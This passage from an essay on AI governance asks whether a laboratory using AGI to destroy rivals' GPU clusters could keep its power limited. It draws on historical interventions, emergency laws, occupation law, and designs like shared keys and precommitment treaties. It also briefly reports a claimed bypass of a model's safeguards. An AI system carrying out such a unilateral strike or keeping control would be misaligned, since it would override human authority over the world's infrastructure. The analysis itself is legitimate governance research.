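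These cases also suggest that a planned successor matters more than a promise to leave. India's declared aim was no more modest than Vietnam's, but India could hand over to leaders in Dhaka who had a claim to govern and didn't need Indian troops to survive. For a laboratory that destroys its rivals' chips, the equivalent would be an existing treaty organization that governments accept for their own reasons.

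### The order against Fable and Mythos

The closest recent example in AI involves a government and a single company. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to let the government test their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The programme was voluntary. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause saying that nothing in it authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

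Some people had predicted this wouldn't last. Trump had postponed an earlier version of the order hours before its signing ceremony, after his former adviser David Sacks passed on industry worries that voluntary review would harden into licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, thought the order was worth having but agreed that a voluntary programme could become the template for a compulsory one. They also warned that without an orderly process, the government would improvise under pressure when a threat arrived, and called this "a recipe for overreach".

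On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality. It was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog called it a strained fit.

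The two sides disagreed about the danger. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and get it to produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique was narrow, had turned up only minor, already known software flaws, and gave people nothing they couldn't get from other public models. Anthropic complied anyway. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in statute.

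The ban was very short, so judged by duration alone, the order was a limited intervention. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the government let some American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day.

The habit of asking permission lasted longer. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited for the administration's approval in July before a general launch. The government finished its framework for testing models in August but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did, because every company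 had seen what could happen to one that refused. It accepts that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that no public rule would stop a president from using the same power to favour friends or punish critics.

By October, outsiders still couldn't tell which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments, according to the policy analyst Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026). In November, the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

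This case concerns hacking rather than AGI, and a government regulating a company on its own territory has a far better claim to authority than a laboratory attacking its rivals. Companies also remain formally free to ignore the framework. But the case shows how a preventive measure can keep affecting behavior after it ends, which its start and end dates alone don't reveal. The Commerce Department lifted the ban in under three weeks but kept a credible threat of another, which was enough to change how companies behaved.

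### How far to trust these cases

Three of the ten interventions, those in Lagos, Iraq and Cambodia, turned into something most people would call rule. If the ten were a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%, so the count is very weak evidence about the next intervention.

These cases aren't a random sample either. People remember interventions that led to wars, colonies or scandals, and forget the customs officer who blocked a shipment of centrifuge parts. Including such cases would make prevention look much more likely to stay limited. The interventions also influenced one another. The raid on Osirak contributed to the weapons programme that inspectors later dismantled, and the memory of that programme made people believe, wrongly, that Iraq had one in 2003.

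States carried out all ten interventions, and they had armies, neighbours and territorial interests that an AI laboratory wouldn't have. A laboratory might therefore be less tempted to run a country's schools. But states often leave because of the money and lives they lose by staying. Vietnam withdrew when its economy was in trouble and Soviet aid was shrinking, and American voters grew tired of casualties in Iraq. An actor whose AGI could enforce a ban cheaply and without losing soldiers would lack one of the most reliable reasons to leave. The historical record may therefore lead us to underestimate how hard it would be to get such an actor to stop.

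Because there are so few cases, we can learn more from the mechanisms that kept interventions going than from how often they stayed limited or turned into rule. Several of these mechanisms would also affect an AGI ban.

### Why interveners stay

The simplest reason a limited intervention turns into rule is that the danger returns. The Khmer Rouge regrouped across a border, and Iranian scientists still knew how to enrich uranium after the bombing. Britain's naval campaign against the slave trade could end because the trade depended on buyers, and governments in Brazil and Cuba eventually closed those markets. Knowledge of how to build AGI would be more like the scientists' knowledge than like a market that governments can close, and it would become more dangerous each year as the computation needed for training fell.

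Targets also resist, which makes the enforcer's job larger. Kosoko's escape to Epe gave the British a reason to keep protecting his rival. People who expect bombs dig tunnels, and an enforcer who could once count buildings from a satellite then needs spies and informers. The same would happen if a strike on large data centres led governments to hide smaller ones under hospitals or inside military bases. Inspecting those would require a right to enter almost any building in the world, which supporters of the first strike may not have had in mind.

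An intervener may also become responsible for the consequences of its intervention. The Americans dissolved Iraq's army and then had to do its work. Even in the naval campaign against the slave trade, a captain who had freed 300 people couldn't leave them on a beach where traders would recapture them. Britain took most of the people it rescued to Sierra Leone, which it governed as a colony. Officials there could enlist them or bind them as apprentices for up to fourteen years, so they were hardly free.

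If a laboratory melted every large GPU cluster, the hospitals, banks and air-traffic systems that relied on those chips would stop working properly. The laboratory might own the only AI left that could schedule operations or reroute aircraft. People would die if it refused to help, but to help it would have to decide which hospitals came first. It could easily be running essential services within a week without ever having wanted to. To avoid this, it would have to spare shared computers or arrange beforehand for somebody else to handle emergencies.

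The people who carry out an intervention can also come to benefit from continuing it. The Royal Navy paid its crews a bounty for each captive they freed, and critics accused captains of waiting to chase slave ships until they had captives aboard. *The Lagos Consulate, 1851–1861* credits Benjamin Campbell, the first substantive consul, with laying the foundations of British rule. A consul's influence depended on Lagos needing a consul, and he was one of London's main sources of information about whether it still did.

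An agency enforcing an AGI ban would have the same conflict. Its inspectors would know more than anyone else about hidden projects and how fast training was improving, and their jobs would depend on the danger remaining serious. Even honest inspectors could favor extending the ban, because if they wrongly declared the danger over they might contribute to everyone's death, but if they wrongly extended the ban they would probably never find out. A judge would therefore need evidence from someone other than the inspectors, even if the judge had no stake in the ban.

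## Legal limits on temporary power

Even a judge with no stake in an AGI ban needs a rule to apply, such as a date when the enforcer's power ends or a list of what the enforcer may do. Governments have set limits like these on emergency powers for more than two thousand years. If the limits work, people could authorize an actor to stop AGI projects and keep its power limited to that.

Limiting an action doesn't authorize it, though. If you lend a friend your car until noon, the deadline is part of the permission, but a stranger who takes the car and leaves a note promising to return it by noon still has no permission. A laboratory that promises to stand down after one strike is likewise acting without permission, even if the promise is sincere.

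### The Roman dictatorship

In an emergency, one of Rome's two consuls (its elected heads of government) could name a dictator, usually on the Senate's advice. The dictator outranked every other magistrate, but only for a named task, such as fighting a particular war or holding an election while both consuls were away. By tradition he had at most six months. The historian Mark Wilson doubts that this was a firm rule, since Livy describes a dictator who objected to the limit as an innovation. But custom required dictators to resign once they had finished their task, and most did so quickly.

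Other people could hold a dictator to his task. In 363 BC, the Romans appointed Lucius Manlius dictator to hammer a nail into a temple wall, a ritual against plague, but he began raising troops for a war. The tribunes, who protected ordinary citizens against magistrates, forced him to resign before he could fight, and one of them prosecuted him the next year. The Senate also controlled the money a dictator could spend, and his soldiers were citizens with farms to go back to. The office was sometimes abused, as in 352 BC, when a dictator supposedly appointed for a war was really there to get two aristocrats elected consuls. Still, historians know of no dictator in the first three centuries of the office who kept power by force.

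The Romans stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC, partly because a dictator's six-month term was too short for wars in Spain or Greece. Instead, they extended the commands of ordinary generals, sometimes for years, and soldiers came to depend on these generals for pay and land. The limits on dictators did not apply to these generals.

Lucius Cornelius Sulla led an army into Rome, and in 82 BC an assembly made him dictator with the task of writing laws and reconstituting the state. The law appointing him also approved everything he had already done, including having his enemies killed. Sulla resigned within about three years, but Julius Caesar was dictator for eleven days in 49 BC, then for about a year, then for a term of ten years, and early in 44 BC he became dictator for life, a few weeks before he was assassinated.

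The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, used this history in *Dictatorship* (1921) to distinguish two kinds of dictator. A *commissarial* dictator receives a commission from the existing constitution and suspends parts of it to save it. A *sovereign* dictator claims to act directly for the people and creates the conditions for a new constitution. Manlius had a commission to drive in a nail. Sulla's task was to remake the state, which was so broad that confining him to it did little to restrain him.

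A laboratory that melts the GPUs and leaves governments to carry on has the task of a commissarial dictator, but nobody has appointed it, so it would have to appeal directly to humanity for its authority, as a sovereign dictator does. If it then chose the "healthy process" that Soares wants to decide the long-term future, it would also be taking on a sovereign dictator's task.

### Laws that expire

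Bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people on November 21, 1974. Eight days later, Britain enacted the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. It let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge, and let ministers bar people from Great Britain and send them to Northern Ireland. The home secretary, Roy Jenkins, called these powers draconian. The powers would lapse after six months unless Parliament renewed them.

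Parliament kept renewing the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974, and passed new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989. In 1983, an official review by Lord Jellicoe recommended removing the words "Temporary Provisions" from the title. A permanent statute replaced the temporary ones in 2001, after 26 years. The renewals weren't obviously an abuse, because the IRA kept bombing until the late 1990s. But any member of Parliament who voted to let the powers lapse also risked being blamed for the next attack.

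Temporary powers sometimes end on time. In 2006, the UK Parliament let police hold terrorism suspects for 28 days, subject to yearly renewal. The government that took office in 2010 hadn't introduced the power and didn't have to defend it, and it allowed the limit to fall back to 14 days the following January.

An expiry date offers no protection when the holder of a power controls the people who vote on renewing it. Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, had a four-year limit. By 1937, the Nazis had approved every member of the Reichstag, which renewed the Act that year and again in 1939.

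### Emergencies that presidents renew

In the 1970s, a Senate committee found that four outdated national emergencies were still in force in the United States, including Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933 (Little, History.com). Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. An emergency now ends on its anniversary unless the president gives notice within the preceding 90 days that it will continue (Congressional Record, *Report of the Continuation of the National Emergency*, 2026).

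The United States had 48 national emergencies in force in early 2026, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. President Trump declared another in August to protect the electricity grid (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency*, 2026), so there are now probably about 49. President Carter declared the oldest on November 14, 1979, ten days after Iranian students took hostages at the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but Trump continued the emergency for another year because relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" (White House, *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran*, 2026).

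Presidents can renew a national emergency even when few of its measures remain in force. In May 2003, President Bush declared one to protect a development fund for Iraq. According to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), a 2014 order ended its substantive provisions but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026. Presidents can also give very short reasons for renewal, such as "the terrorist threat continues", quoted in Zhang's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (2026).

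Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, explains that the 1976 Act was meant to let Congress check the president by allowing both houses to end an emergency without his signature. The Supreme Court ruled legislative vetoes of this kind unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now needs a two-thirds majority to end an emergency if the president vetoes its resolution. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

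Sometimes Congress has avoided voting at all. The Act requires Congress to consider every six months whether an emergency should end. In 2025, while Trump was using emergency powers to impose tariffs, the House stopped the count of days toward a vote by adopting a rule that each remaining day of its session "shall not constitute a calendar day" under the relevant part of the Act. National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules* objects that members who dislike the law should amend it.

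The courts did better at limiting what the president could do. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that the emergency law Trump had used to impose tariffs doesn't authorize them (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026). The ruling left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it a month later, according to the Brennan Center.

Most of these emergencies are fairly narrow, because other statutes define the powers they make available. Typically, the government freezes the assets of particular foreigners or forbids trade with them. Even when such restrictions last forty-seven years, they don't amount to a general power to rule. Diamond argues that presidents are showing less restraint, citing an emergency declared over insufficient energy, which the administration used to keep coal plants open while it obstructed wind farms.

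Reformers want to change who has to act to end or continue an emergency. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* recommends requiring presidents to estimate how long each emergency will last. A bill announced in *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (Office of Congressman Steve Cohen, 2026) would go further and end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. This could make long emergencies much less likely. If an independent legislature had a 5% chance of refusing each annual renewal, an emergency would have only about a 9% chance of surviving 47 renewals.

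For an AGI ban, that 5% would also be a danger. It gives the ban a 40% chance of lapsing within ten years, perhaps through ordinary political deadlock, and a reckless project may need only one gap. It would be safer to keep the ban in force and let only the enforcer's appointment expire. If the legislature missed the deadline, the enforcer would lose the job and a successor named in advance would take over.

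### The law of occupation

An occupying army usually has no permission from the people it controls, but international law limits it anyway. Article 43 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 requires an occupier to restore public order and safety as far as possible, while respecting the country's existing laws "unless absolutely prevented". This applies whether or not the invasion was legal, and an occupier doesn't gain authorization by complying.

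After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Coalition Provisional Authority issued 100 orders. Measures to get police back on the streets fitted easily within article 43 of the Hague Regulations, and the Fourth Geneva Convention allows some further changes for security and orderly government. Order 39, which let foreigners own 100% of most kinds of Iraqi business, is much harder to defend because it had little to do with restoring public order.

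Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised in March 2003 that major economic reforms would need the Security Council's approval. In Resolution 1483, passed that May, the Council told the occupiers to obey the Hague Regulations but also gave them a role in Iraq's economic reconstruction. Lawyers still disagree about whether that role covered Order 39. No court stopped the order, and Iraq's interim constitution kept the occupiers' orders in force until Iraqi legislators changed them.

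Strictly obeying limits on temporary power can also have bad results. Read literally, article 43 of the Hague Regulations might have required the Allies to preserve Nazi racial laws in 1945. The Allies repealed these laws, and justified their wider powers by Germany's unconditional surrender and the collapse of its government.

A laboratory that had to run hospitals and air traffic control after melting the world's GPUs would be in the position of an occupier. A rule modelled on article 43 would require it to restore those services under each country's existing laws, and forbid it to reform them. That would give its staff clear instructions in a chaotic first week. But the occupation of Iraq suggests that if nobody can overrule the laboratory, its own lawyers will decide which laws it is "absolutely prevented" from respecting.

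### Buchanan and Keohane's rules for preventive force

*The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) concerns military action against harms that are neither happening nor imminent. A strike on an unfinished AGI project would be such an action. Buchanan and Keohane reject both a complete ban on preventive force and letting each state judge for itself. They would require a state to present its evidence to the Security Council beforehand and agree by contract to an investigation by an impartial body afterward. If the Council refused authorization, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies. If the investigation found that the evidence had been false, the attacker would face penalties, such as paying compensation. States that had blocked a justified attack would also have to answer for it.

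Suppose the United States believes that in three months a foreign laboratory will start training an AGI that has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and wants to destroy the laboratory's $50 billion cluster. It would show the UN Security Council satellite pictures, records of chip purchases and perhaps testimony from a former employee. If the laboratory is in China, China can veto the strike. A coalition of democracies might then approve it, but the Chinese government would have little reason to accept that decision. The hearing would also warn the laboratory, though the laboratory would struggle to hide such a large cluster in three months.

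An attack on an AGI project is harder to review afterwards than an attack over chemical weapons. Investigators in Iraq could look for nerve gas and find none, but once somebody has destroyed an AGI project, nobody can find out what it would have done. Even if the 10% estimate was right, most such projects would have been harmless, so a rule that punished attacks on harmless projects would punish most justified attacks.

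The reviewers should therefore judge the evidence. They could check how many chips the laboratory had, when it planned to start, and which safety tests it had skipped. The United States would face a penalty if it had lied or been careless about these facts. Even if it had been honest, it might owe the developers compensation for their cluster.

Penalties also have to be very large. If destroying the laboratory would be worth $200 billion to American AI companies, and reviewers have a 50% chance of exposing fabricated evidence, only a penalty above $400 billion removes the incentive to lie. The Council could ask for the money as a deposit before the strike. But a deposit wouldn't deter a state that expected its own AGI to make it richer than everyone else combined.

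If the Council refuses to authorize an attack and the AGI kills everyone, nobody is left to punish for wrongly blocking it. The threat of a penalty could therefore influence voters only where the disaster would leave survivors, or where proof of the danger emerged in time. Buchanan and Keohane wanted to make both sides careful, but their scheme would put much more pressure on those who want to act than on those who refuse.

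Steven Lee's *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) disputes that preventive force can be justified this way. But even if reductivists are right that no vote can justify a wrongful attack, a hearing would still help stop attacks whose supporters couldn't convince anyone else.

### Belfield's agreement between rivals

In *The Rival AI Deployment Problem* (2022), AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield imagines a time before anyone has the decisive system, when a state has strong evidence that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The state can accept the deployment, threaten the rival, or negotiate. Acceptance lets the rival choose the safety precautions and perhaps the values that shape the future, while threats could start a war. Belfield considers an agreement the least bad option. It would set when and how anyone may deploy advanced AI, including which safety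 tests the AI must pass and which goals it may serve.

In a comment under *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Belfield suggests that the major states could reach an agreement first, followed by non-proliferation treaties and then rules for companies and individuals. He compares 2022 to early 1962, when people had worked out the ideas behind nuclear arms control but governments hadn't yet signed the treaties. The talks that led to the 1972 nuclear agreement might have begun in 1968 if the Soviet Union hadn't invaded Czechoslovakia the day before they were due to start. If an agreement has to be ready within two years, a few delays like that would prevent it.

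The great advantage of this timing is that, while neither state has AGI, each can still punish the other for cheating, for example by leaving the agreement and resuming its own project. That protection disappears once one of them has a system that can stop the other.

### When nobody else can enforce the limit

Rome's tribunes could stop the dictator Manlius, who wanted an army, but nobody in Rome could stop the dictator Sulla, who already had one. An actor able to stop every AGI project on Earth might also be too powerful for anyone to stop. It could sign a treaty limiting its power to six months and keep that power long after the limit expired.

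A legal limit can sometimes be enforced by an institution with less force than the one it restrains. The US Supreme Court has no army, yet presidents usually obey it because they depend on thousands of officials, soldiers and lower-court judges who might refuse illegal orders. A laboratory whose AGI did most of the work would depend on far fewer people, so to restrain the laboratory, others would have to make it dependent on people again.

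#### Sharing the controls

Several governments could each hold a key that the AGI needs in order to act. Suppose there are five keyholders, and each has a 10% chance of agreeing to abuse the power and a 90% chance of agreeing to use it in a real emergency. If they decide independently, the number of keys required has these effects:

| Keys required | Chance of abuse | Chance of acting in an emergency |
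|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | over 99.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | over 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

Three keys look like a good compromise. A similar rule would raise the chance of retiring Neyman's night watchman from 33% to 94% by letting any three of the five powers in that example decide, instead of requiring all five.

Real governments don't decide independently, and three that shared an enemy might well abuse the power together. The keys must also control something the AGI can't replace, such as its electricity or an encrypted part of its software. The governments would need to hold the keys before the AGI could act, because afterwards the laboratory could refuse to hand them over.

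#### Proving that the AGI is gone

A laboratory could instead destroy its AGI after the strike and invite inspectors to check. South Africa did something similar with nuclear weapons, announcing in 1993 that it had dismantled six bombs. International inspectors then compared its uranium stocks with years of production records and found no sign that anything was missing.

Uranium is easier to account for than software. A factory can produce only a limited amount, so if enough for a bomb goes missing, the records will show a shortfall, whereas copying an AGI leaves the original intact. Inspectors would have to watch the system from the beginning, ideally in a building that no data could leave without their approval. The laboratory could also destroy the chips needed to run a hidden copy, but as software became more efficient, a copy would need fewer chips. If no copy of the AGI remains, somebody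 else has to enforce the ban.

#### Agreeing beforehand

In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane discuss how states could authorize intervention in advance. A fragile democracy could ask its allies to send troops if generals overthrew its government, much as a gambler can ask a casino to refuse him entry. Similarly, countries could agree now that if anyone on their territory starts an unlicensed AGI project, a named coalition may disable that project's chips and nothing else.

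This agreement would be real authorization, and much better than a promise, because the countries would set the limits themselves. It wouldn't cover countries that refused to sign. It wouldn't physically restrain a coalition that stayed too long, but everyone would know exactly when the coalition's permission ended. Engineers and soldiers who had joined a lawful mission could then refuse to continue once it became unlawful. If the AGI didn't need their help, the limits would have to be part of its training, and every signatory would have to be able to check that they were there.

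#### Asking afterwards

Sometimes there is no time to get authorization first. When the American Civil War began in April 1861, Congress wasn't in session, and President Lincoln enlarged the army without its permission. He called Congress back for July 4 and asked it to approve what he had done, which it did in August. West African states also acted first in 1990, when they sent troops into Liberia without Security Council authorization. The Council commended their efforts the following January.

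Approval after the fact can excuse someone who had to act quickly, but it comes too late for the people affected to prevent the act, and those who died because of it have no say. It also means little unless the people giving it are free to refuse. Congress could have denied Lincoln money for his soldiers, whereas the assembly that approved Sulla's killings was voting in a city his army had captured.

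If a laboratory melted every large GPU cluster and then asked for approval with its AGI still running, its position would be closer to Sulla's. It could move closer to Lincoln's by first handing control of the AGI to people who might refuse, including governments whose computers it had destroyed. They might order it to pay compensation or put its directors on trial.
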